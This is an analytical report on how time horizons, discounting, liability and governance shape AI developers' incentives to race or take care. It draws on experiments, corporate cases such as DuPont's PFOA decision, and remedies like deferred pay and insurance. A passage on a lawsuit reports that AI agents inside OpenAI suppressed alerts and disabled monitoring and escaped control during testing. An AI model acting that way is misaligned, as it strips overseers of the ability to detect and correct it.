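Any payment will come much later. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 128 days after the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every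 major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Some consequences came sooner. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), said it was strengthening its safeguards and investing significantly more in its ability to intervene when AI misbehaves.

Discounting weakens the incentive only slightly in a case like this. At 10% a year, a wait of 128 days reduces the weight of a loss by about 3%. If the case took five years, the reduction would be 39%, which is substantial but much smaller than the effect of never bearing the loss.

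The harm also came before part of the prize. According to OpenAI, the models behind the attack included one it had not yet released. For that model, the order of events was closer to the race models in which disaster happens during development than to those in which a developer wins the prize first and does harm later.

Other incidents may stay hidden for longer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a passage of the complaint in which OpenAI tells the state that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If AI systems can do this, developers may take longer to discover harm as the systems become more capable.

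### How an unknown date changes the weight of a loss

Suppose that a system is certain to do harm, after ten years on average, and that its developer discounts at 10% a year. If the developer knows that the harm will come after exactly ten years, the loss keeps 37% of its weight. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is constant at 10% a year, which also makes the average delay ten years. With a hazard rate h and a discount rate r, the loss keeps the fraction

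h/(h + r)

of its weight, which here is 50%. The average date is the same, but the developer has more reason to be careful.

A simpler case, in which the harm is equally likely to come at once or after 20 years, shows why. Immediate harm keeps all of its weight and harm after 20 years keeps 14%, for an average of 57%. That is more than the weight of harm known to come in year ten, because discounting removes the most weight in the early years, so harm coming ten years sooner adds more weight than harm coming ten years later removes.

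The difference is greater for people with short horizons. Someone who discounts at 10% and looks only five years ahead gives no weight to harm that will come in exactly ten years. If the harm instead has a constant hazard rate, there is a 39% chance that it comes within five years, and the loss keeps 32% of its weight after discounting.

Not all uncertainty has this effect. The table below, calculated for this report, compares four beliefs about the date of harm. The average delay is ten years in each case, and the discount rate is 10%.

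| Belief about the date of harm | Weight with no horizon | Weight with a five-year horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| After exactly ten years | 37% | 0% |
| Not in the first five years, then at a constant hazard rate | 40% | 0% |
| Equally likely at any time in the next 20 years | 43% | 20% |
| At a constant hazard rate from the start | 50% | 32% |

In the second row, the developer is very unsure when the harm will come but confident that it won't come for five years. An executive who plans to leave by then still ignores the harm. Uncertainty makes such an executive careful only if the harm could come soon.

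Not knowing the date can also make people less careful. If someone with a five-year horizon knows that the harm will come in exactly four years, the loss keeps 67% of its weight. If the harm instead has a constant hazard rate with the same average delay, the weight falls to 59%, because some of the possible dates lie beyond the horizon.

An unknown date matters most when the loss is much larger than the prize. In the two-developer example, developers who know the date stay fully careful for a delay of up to ln(D/B)/r years. With a constant hazard rate, they do so for an average delay of up to (D/B − 1)/r years. At a discount rate of 10%, the limits in years are:

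| Loss D as a multiple of the prize B | Longest delay, known date | Longest average delay, constant hazard rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.25 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 90 |
| 100 | 46 | 990 |

An average delay of 990 years means a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. If the loss is 100 times the prize, that risk is enough to keep the developers careful, provided it begins on the day of release.

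A fixed horizon is also less dangerous when the date of harm is unknown. If the hazard rate is constant and the average delay is ten years, a manager with a five-year horizon would count a loss of 100 times the prize as 32 times the prize, and would still choose full safety.

Gradual harm is discounted like sudden harm on an unknown date. A loss that builds up evenly over 20 years keeps 43% of its weight, the same as a sudden loss that is equally likely at any time in those 20 years. A slow loss of human influence could therefore give developers more reason for caution than a sudden disaster known to come at the average date of those losses, but only if developers recognized the early losses and bore some of them.

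### An experiment with uncertain deadlines

People may not respond to an unknown date as these calculations assume. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, observed 246 people, mostly students in Brussels, playing a game in groups of six. Each person began with 40 units of money, worth €30, and could give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in every round. Everyone kept their remaining money if the fund reached 120 units by the end; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that all six lost it. The group could reach the target if each person gave 20 units, but anyone who gave less would keep more if the others made up the difference.

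In 12 groups, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. In 14 groups, it lasted at least eight rounds, with a one-in-three chance of ending after the eighth and each later round. In the other 15, it lasted at least six rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the sixth and each later round. All participants knew the game lasted ten rounds on average.

Earlier theoretical work suggested that people would put off giving if they knew when the disaster would come. In the experiment, people gave more in the first five rounds when the end was less certain. Successful groups with an uncertain end reached the target by round eight on average, while those with a known end needed all ten rounds.

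Giving earlier did not make the groups more successful. Eight of the 12 groups with a known end reached the target, compared with nine of the 14 with a mildly uncertain end and seven of the 15 with the most uncertain one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that these differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.50). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

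The groups with the most uncertain end also had a harder task. To be sure of finishing within six rounds, a group had to raise 20 of a possible 24 units a round. The game ended before an eighth round for eight of these 15 groups, so bad luck with the dice probably explains part of their lower success rate.

People's contributions also varied more when the end was uncertain. In successful groups, 44% of participants gave exactly 20 units in total when the end was known, but only 19% did when it was most uncertain, and most of the rest gave more. People in successful groups with an uncertain end also tended to give more after the others had given more. If AI developers behaved similarly, one company's early restraint might encourage others to follow, but a company that saw its rivals do less for safety would also do less.

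The game had no prize for finishing first, and the participants lost their money in the same session, so discounting did not affect their choices. The results support the idea that people begin prevention sooner when disaster could come early, but give little reason to expect that they will do enough to prevent it.

### When a quiet period looks like proof of safety

As time passes without harm, people may conclude that a system is safe. Suppose that a developer sees a 30% chance that its system is unsafe, and that an unsafe system causes a disaster at a constant hazard rate h. If u is the chance at the start that the system is unsafe, then after t quiet years the chance is

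u × exp(−ht) / [1 − u + u × exp(−ht)]

With an average delay of ten years, it falls from 30% to 21% after five quiet years and to 14% after ten.

If the developer knows that an unsafe system would do harm after exactly ten years, it learns nothing from the years without harm before then, so the chance that the system is unsafe stays at 30%. The expected loss grows as the date gets closer because it is discounted over fewer years. The next table, an original calculation with a discount rate of 10%, shows the loss a developer expects if it keeps the system in use, as a share of the full loss from a disaster.

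| Years since release without harm | Harm after exactly ten years | Constant hazard rate, ten years on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11% | 15% |
| 5 | 18% | 10% |
| 9 | 27% | 7% |

An unknown date makes the developer more careful at the start and less careful later.

The developer can reasonably become less worried over time if it is right about how soon an unsafe system would do harm. If it is wrong, it can become far too confident. Suppose it initially puts the chance that its system is unsafe at 30%, and expects an unsafe system to cause a disaster after one year on average. After three years without a disaster, it will lower that chance to 2%. If the true average is ten years, the chance should still be 24%, and if no harm is possible in the first five years, it should still be 30%.

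When the hazard rises rapidly, people who judge the danger by the early months can badly underestimate it, even in a fast scenario. In Gan's version of the 18-month takeoff, there is a 71% chance that the first 15 months pass without a catastrophe. If they do, the chance of a catastrophe in the last three months is 65%.

In Choi and colleagues' two-period model, a firm that releases a system cannot make this mistake. An unsafe system always causes a catastrophe in the period in which the firm releases it, so a quiet first period proves that the system is safe. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and avoids further harm, so releasing it works like an experiment.

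For example, suppose a single firm has no useful safety test, and that a safe system earns it 1 in each period while an unsafe one costs it 4. With only one period, the firm would release the system if the chance that it was unsafe was below 20%. With two periods of equal weight, the firm would accept any risk below 33%, because a safe system would earn money in both periods and the firm could withdraw an unsafe one after the first.

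A good test can make waiting worthwhile. Choi and colleagues assume that a test never flags a safe system as unsafe but misses some unsafe ones. If it detects 60% of unsafe systems, a clean result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 30% to 15%. With the same payoffs, the firm releases without testing only when the risk is below 29%. Between 29% and 38%, it tests first and releases after a clean result, and above 38% it never releases.

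Choi and colleagues point out that what a firm learns by releasing a system is worth nothing if the firm can't withdraw an unsafe one. In that case, without a test, the firm accepts a risk of only 20%, the same as it would if there were one period.

Their model changes in a different way if harm stays hidden for longer. In the following original extension, an unsafe system earns 1 in the first period, like a safe one, and costs the firm 4 in the second. The firm cannot test the system and must release it now or never. The table shows the highest risk the firm accepts.

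| Weight given to the second period | Harm visible at once, withdrawal possible | Harm visible at once, withdrawal impossible | Harm hidden until the second period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 20% | 60% |

How quickly harm becomes visible can determine whether impatience makes a firm more or less likely to release a system early. If harm shows at once and the firm can withdraw the system, an impatient firm is more cautious because it cares less about the profits it could earn in the second period. If harm stays hidden, an impatient firm is more reckless because it has already earned money by the time the loss arrives.

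A rival's clean record can also mislead a firm. Choi and colleagues assume that the two firms' risks are correlated, because developers build most AI systems in similar ways from a small number of base models. Suppose each firm's system has a 30% chance of being unsafe and the correlation is 0.5. If one firm releases its system and nothing goes wrong for a period, the other can lower its estimate of its own risk to 15% without testing.

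A firm can learn about the risks of its own system by watching a rival's release, which gives it a reason to let the rival go first. In the model, when tests are poor and the risks are closely related, both firms may wait even though they would earn more in total if both released early. If harm is hidden at first, a rival's first period reveals little, so waiting loses much of its benefit, but the firm that waits still loses market share. If that firm treats the absence of visible harm as proof of safety, it may release a system that is as dangerous as before.

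Choi and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans (2025) on whether society should wait to use AI until it understands the harms. He finds that the answer depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them. If people can learn only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting. If the harm is irreversible, people who learn by using AI may learn too late. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about extinction and permanent takeover. It wants assessors to estimate the risk in advance, because a single failure would be final.

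Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption, a compromise between waiting and immediate release. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the best path is slow at first and speeds up later. This works well if serious harm would appear during the slow stage. If the harm takes longer to appear, society could speed up adoption just before the danger becomes visible. A longer trial would help only if it lasted long enough for the harm to appear or included tests that could detect it sooner.

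## How far ahead executives and investors look

The calculations so far assume discount rates from 3% to 40% a year and horizons of four or five years. Evidence about how far ahead decision-makers look comes mostly from laboratory games and from industries other than AI. It is easy to misread, because a company that ignores a distant harm may be impatient or may expect to escape the consequences.

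### A climate game with delayed rewards

In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of delay directly. People in groups of six received €40 each. Over ten rounds, they chose how much to give to a fund for climate advertising and kept the rest. If a group gave at least €120, every member earned another €45. If it gave less, there was a 90% chance of losing the €45.

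The groups differed only in what happened to the €45. Some people received it the next day and others after seven weeks. In a third version, the experimenters spent it on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit later generations. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

| What happened to the reward | Groups that reached €120 | Average given per group |
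|---|---:|---:|
| Paid the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Paid after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Spent on oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Ordinary discounting cannot explain the drop at seven weeks. If everyone gives €20, each person avoids a 90% chance of losing €45, an expected gain of €40.50. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a seven-week wait makes that gain only about 1% smaller. The simplest form of present bias does not explain the drop either, because it reduces a reward due tomorrow as much as one due in seven weeks. People may have doubted that the later payment would arrive, or expected the rest of their group to give less. The drop could also be due to luck, since with ten groups in each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

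Chance is unlikely to explain why all 11 oak-tree groups failed. But that version changed who received the benefit as well as when. The players stood to earn nothing from the trees, so even a perfectly patient person who cared only about their own earnings would have given nothing. The result shows how little people will pay to protect others, but not how much of their reluctance comes from the delay. A version that gave the €45 to strangers the next day would help separate the effect of the delay from the effect of who benefits.

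Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, points out that the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish each other, so they probably cooperated less than they otherwise would have. One oak-tree group still reached €116.

### Experiments designed as AI races

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer in subject but does not vary the delay. They analysed data from 338 people recruited online. In each round, a safe choice paid 1 unit and an unsafe choice 2.4 if the rival chose safely, or 0.6 and 2 if the rival did not. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received a prize of 100. The three versions differed only in the maximum risk of losing everything at the end, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

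The rules reward recklessness only in some circumstances. In the version with a 90% risk of losing everything, two players who always choose safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect 6.8. A player who stays safe against a rival who always chooses unsafe loses the race and gets only 5.4, so choosing unsafe is the better response to such a rival.

In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions in how often people chose unsafe. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In analyses they had not planned, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing unsafe next by 80% to 90%. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though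 this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models.

These findings support the view that rivalry drives carelessness, but they don't show whether impatience does too, because every player faced any setback as soon as the race ended. An experimenter could test impatience by paying out each round's earnings immediately and imposing the setback weeks later.

The follow-up with language models has the same limitation. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

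The models may not have understood what they were risking. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story framing the game affected the model's choices only when P meant safe. If a model cannot calculate what it could lose at the end of a race, its choice of the higher payment now does not reveal a discount rate.

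### Earnings targets and safety at work

Regular earnings reports can push companies to put short-term results ahead of long-term value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies, most of them chief financial officers. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. The survey also found that 78% would give up some economic value for smooth earnings.

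The survey also included a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year at a company with a 12% cost of capital. The project was worth doing, but it would lower the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
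| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The largest drop comes where the project would make the company miss the forecast. A high discount rate might make executives reject the project, but its effect would be the same in every row. Technology companies were more sensitive, with an average 51% chance of taking on the project in the second row, compared with 61% for other companies.

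The company in this example loses the later profits itself, so nobody escapes liability. The example shows short-term behavior, but a patient executive who wanted to remain in charge might make the same choice. The executives told Graham and colleagues that investors treat a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes how eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent. More than three quarters of the executives agreed that concern for a manager's reputation helps explain the wish to hit targets, while only 40% said the same of employees' bonuses. One said they would lose their job if they missed the target.

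Only about a tenth of eligible executives answered the survey, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. In interviews, 15 of 20 executives said companies would or should take such steps, but only if the sacrifice was not too large. An executive who postpones a good project for a few months might not accept a greater chance of disaster for the same reason.

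Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records from the US workplace safety regulator to compare companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. In their article for CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that met or just beat their forecasts. The trade publication OHS Insider describes this as about one injured worker in 24 instead of one in 27, in data from 2002 to 2011. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision.

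The pattern was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to pay more attention to injuries when their company bears more of the cost. Some of that cost comes later, for example when the company finds it harder to recruit. Caskey and Ozel's results are therefore consistent both with short-sightedness and with employers bearing only part of the harm.

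*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance or unions are weak. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This is compatible with the earlier finding about forecasts, because a forecast just within reach puts pressure on managers, while outsiders who study a company closely can make problems harder to hide. Neither study assigned forecasts or analysts at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of both results.

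### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

These cases involve delays of months or a few years, but DuPont paid the largest penalty for a 1984 decision 33 years later. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. By 1984, people inside DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. They had just learned that it was in the drinking water of nearby communities. The executives could stop using PFOA, burn off the emissions in an incinerator, or continue as before. They chose to continue, and doubled production.

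The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in 1984 values. By a deliberately low estimate, the pollution did $369 million of harm to people living nearby. DuPont's known penalties eventually exceeded $1.1 billion, but the company paid most of them in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year to get a 1984 value of about $100 million. For a manager who cared only about shareholders, the incinerator was worth building only if the chance of punishment was above 19%.

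Shapira and Zingales argue that the probability must have looked lower than that, because the victims won through several unlikely events. Their lawyer had made a career of defending chemical companies and knew how to search company records. DuPont's staff had written frankly in personal emails without realizing that the company's servers stored them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to allow people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If four independent events each have a 50% chance, all four will happen only about 6% of the time.

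An original calculation separates the effect of the delay from the effect of the low chance of punishment. Adjusted for the 4.2% annual inflation that people expected in 1984, the penalties come to about $370 million in 1984 dollars. If DuPont had faced that bill immediately, the incinerator would have been worthwhile at any chance of punishment above 5%. The delay therefore changes the decision at a 6% chance, but at a 3% chance polluting would have been cheaper even with immediate punishment.

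DuPont could have earned 9.8% by lending to the US government, so the discount rate in this calculation does not imply that the company was unusually impatient. The managers had even less to fear than the company. By the time the news came out, those involved in the 1980s had died, had retired or were not mentioned in the press.

DuPont also helped create the delay. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to wait until someone sued. In 1994 the company numbered the copies of an internal memo so it could collect and shred them. It later spun off the division responsible for PFOA. In the two-developer example, the date of the loss is fixed, but a company that controls the evidence can postpone the loss and reduce the chance of ever bearing it.

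The DuPont case shows that a respected company can find it profitable to do serious delayed harm. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had a reputation for long-term thinking and seemed unlikely to behave this way. A single case can't show how common such behavior is, and there is no record of what odds the executives had in mind.

### Moving a hazard into a small company

A company can also shift liability to somebody else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that cause disease long after people are exposed to them. They argue that large companies have a reason to hand such work to small ones, which may have closed or have little money by the time victims make claims. Using data on new US firms from 1967 to 1980, they found that small firms tended to enter hazardous industries as exposure to liability grew.

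Suppose a dangerous task earns a small company $5 million a year and will cause $200 million of illness after 25 years. If the company pays out its profits every year, its owners will have received $125 million by then, and it will have almost nothing left to compensate the victims. The owners would take on the task even with a discount rate of zero, because the delay gives them time to take the money out before the illness appears.

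Later evidence supports only part of this account. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) finds that strict liability, under which polluters must pay even if they were not careless, made toxic releases less frequent and less severe overall. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, perhaps because they had specialized in riskier work, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Even small firms able to pay every claim can enter a dangerous industry for ordinary market reasons after liability increases.

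Profit can become similarly separated from liability in AI without anyone planning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Shareholders normally cannot lose more than they invested. If Anthropic caused a disaster that bankrupted it, Microsoft could lose its stake and future orders but would keep the payments it had already received.

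### Early money at AI companies

People at AI companies can collect part of the prize long before the companies earn large profits. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Someone who sells 30% of their shares keeps that money even if a disaster later destroys the company, and loses only the other 70%. Few race models include this mismatch in time between prize and harm. Share sales also create a wide range of horizons within one company, since new staff may have sold nothing and early staff may already be rich.

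Spending commitments can make quick revenue more urgent, much as debt does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, as it had just done, cumulative revenue would pass $800 billion within two years. A company with such large commitments has a strong reason to keep releasing better products, even if it discounts the future very little.

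Anthropic is not about to run out of money. According to thezvi, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. In Evans and Gilpatric's model of bankruptcy, companies take less care when low profits are the main threat to their survival. Low profits would seriously threaten Anthropic only if its growth slowed while its commitments remained.

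A listing adds public shareholders and quarterly forecasts, but the survey by Graham and colleagues suggests that it may shorten executives' horizons less than one would expect. Among executives of public companies, 82% said that meeting targets supports the share price, compared with 39% at private companies. Yet executives of private companies were at least as willing to cut discretionary spending (86%, compared with 80%) and to delay a valuable project (59%, compared with 55%). Profitability seemed to matter more than being listed, since 71% of executives at unprofitable companies would delay the project, compared with 51% at profitable ones. The sample included only 46 private companies, and the survey is more than 20 years old, but it gives little reason to think that AI companies looked far ahead before they planned to list.

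### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 describes rules meant to keep investors from deciding how far ahead the company plans. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, will elect a majority of the board. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, through a company that owns one special share. Public shareholders will have the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so the founders could outvote them even if those shareholders all voted together. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms that end at different times, so investors will need longer to replace the board.

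Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, but they can choose and remove most of the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The filing warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that an early version of the filing said decisions might conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

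These rules give the founders' own time horizons more influence. Each founder held more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, and they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The share that carries their control has no claim on profits, so a founder can give away most of their wealth and still vote. Usually, a founder who sells all their shares gives up control along with the financial risk.

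A founder who gives away 80% of their shares keeps a fifth of the financial prize and bears a fifth of the financial loss, so the donation gives them no financial reason to be more careful. It can make them more careful if they also fear harm that money cannot measure. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a founder, and a disaster would mean losses of 5 in wealth and 4 in personal harm. The prize is larger than the total loss of 9. After the donation, the prize is worth 2 and the total loss is 5, because the loss of wealth falls to 1 but the personal harm is still 4. Giving away shares could therefore encourage caution, unless the founder mainly wants power or a place in history, which they cannot give away with the shares.

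Founder control can also protect a company from shareholders who want more caution. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted shareholder activists' concerns about children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle them. Much depends on what the people in control want. thezvi points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and doubts that the trust will act as a safety body even after enough founders leave.

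OpenAI's business is also overseen by a body with a public purpose, its nonprofit foundation. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation kept the power to appoint the board of the new for-profit company and received a stake of about 26%. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation gains financially when the company's value rises. In December 2025, Business Standard reported that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, which would make a 26% stake worth up to $260 billion. A foundation can look further ahead than an executive who expects to leave in five years, but its charitable work would depend on the same prize that draws the company into the race.

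### Patient investors and founders who expect to be there

Investors have paid for AI development long before it made a profit, which is hard to explain if they ignore everything beyond the next year. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion in December 2025, when it expected to take another two years to break even. If investors want a return of 10% a year and have to wait ten years for it, that valuation makes sense only if they expect the company to be worth about $780 billion by then.

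Some investors may still plan to leave early. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $350 billion in November, so an investor could have almost doubled their money in two months by selling. Such investors have a short horizon but still care about distant profits, because the next buyer will pay for them. The share price can therefore lead them to act as patient owners would.

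However, the price includes only the harm that investors expect the company to bear. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation The Standard reports for Anthropic's listing. Suppose investors come to see a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. Even with no discounting, the risk lowers the company's value by only $15 billion, while the expected damage to others is $50 billion. Patient shareholders would pay at most $15 billion to remove the risk. Their patience makes the company protect itself better, but this helps the public only to the extent that the company and the public share the same losses.

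Founders may have more to lose than investors. DuPont's managers could expect to be gone before anyone discovered what they had done, but a founder who expects dangerous AI in three years can expect to be alive and probably still in charge. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there more than five years after they left OpenAI. With a discount rate of 10% and a 20% yearly chance of leaving, a founder would give a financial loss three years away 41% of its full weight. Leaving the company wouldn't protect them from a global disaster, so only the discount rate applies to their own death, which would get 74%. If they fear that death far more than they want the prize, neither impatience nor the chance of leaving gives them much reason to neglect safety.

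Founders with long horizons may still race. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Its business plan relies on AI that helps to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not develop such AI. Control by seven founders and a trust can free a company from the next quarter's earnings target, but the company still competes with other developers. In Gan's model, that competition makes even perfectly patient labs race.

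## Whether bringing the cost of harm forward raises safety

Making developers pay for harm sooner should make them more careful if they neglect safety because the harm is distant, even if their rivals stay as fast as before. If they neglect safety because they are competing with rivals, earlier payment should do little unless it outweighs the advantage of winning. In that case, sharing the prize or slowing everyone down should work better. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from models and from other industries.

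### Holding back executives' pay

A company can hold back a bonus for several years and cancel it if the work behind it turns out to have caused harm. It can also make executives repay money they have already received, which is known as clawback.

Suppose an executive can earn a $10 million bonus by rushing a release or $8 million by taking more care. The rushed release has a 30% chance of causing a disaster within five years. If the company pays at once, rushing earns the executive $2 million more. If it waits five years and cancels the bonus after a disaster, the rushed release is worth $7 million on average and the careful one $8 million. The executive's discount rate doesn't affect the choice, because both payments would come on the same day.

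Now suppose the company has a rival, rushing guarantees victory, a careful release has only a 50% chance of winning, and coming second earns no bonus. The careful release is then worth $4 million to the executive, and the rushed one is still worth $7 million. The executive therefore rushes, even though the deferral has removed the gap in time. To change that, the board would have to reward careful work even when the company loses.

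Banking offers some evidence. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took out about $1 billion. They collected this money before the losses arrived, which fits the view that early rewards encourage risk.

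In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. The chief executives generally kept their shares and lost heavily. Deferred pay makes executives more careful only if they recognize the danger.

British regulators adopted rules in 2015 that made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, and have since shortened the wait. A similar rule for AI companies would also need to cover share sales, because OpenAI's staff have already received billions of dollars from selling shares. It would still not address harm that appeared after the last payment.

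### Premiums that rise with risk

Insurance can turn a distant loss into a yearly cost. Suppose a company's systems have a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover the expected damage. If the company halved the risk, it could save $50 million at the next renewal, even if no disaster would have happened for decades. A manager who planned to leave in three years would therefore have a reason to reduce the risk.

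Insurance brings the cost of harm forward only if the policy covers all later harm from systems the company releases this year. If it covers only claims people make during the year, a disaster ten years away won't affect the premium until much later.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the law would have to require such insurance. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure itself against one, and existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. As evidence that a requirement can work, the paper cites Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.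 However, these producers were not racing for a single prize, as companies are in models of the AI race.

Insurers can be short-sighted too. Their staff may sell as many policies as possible now and leave the claims to their successors, and some insurers have charged too little to win customers. According to the paper, regulation limits this problem fairly well. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. But an insurer could meet this standard and still be unprepared for an AI catastrophe whose yearly chance is below one in 200.

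The author would prefer a single specialized insurer for the major AI developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would have no competitors to undercut and could fund safety research that benefits every developer. It could also set the same minimum standard for all of them, so no developer would fall behind by meeting it. The proposal is therefore partly a remedy for rivalry. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

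The following original calculation extends Gan's model, in which three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, to find how large premiums would have to be to slow the race. Each lab pays a premium equal to the hazard its own research adds, multiplied by the insured loss. Gan's hurdle, the reduction in hazard needed for a lab to accept another month of delay, falls as the insured loss grows.

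| Insured loss, as a multiple of the lab's present value | Hurdle per month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.75% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.25% | 6% |

A large enough charge therefore raises safety even when rivalry is the main cause of the danger. The labs in the second row want the prize as much as before, but they now lose more from danger.

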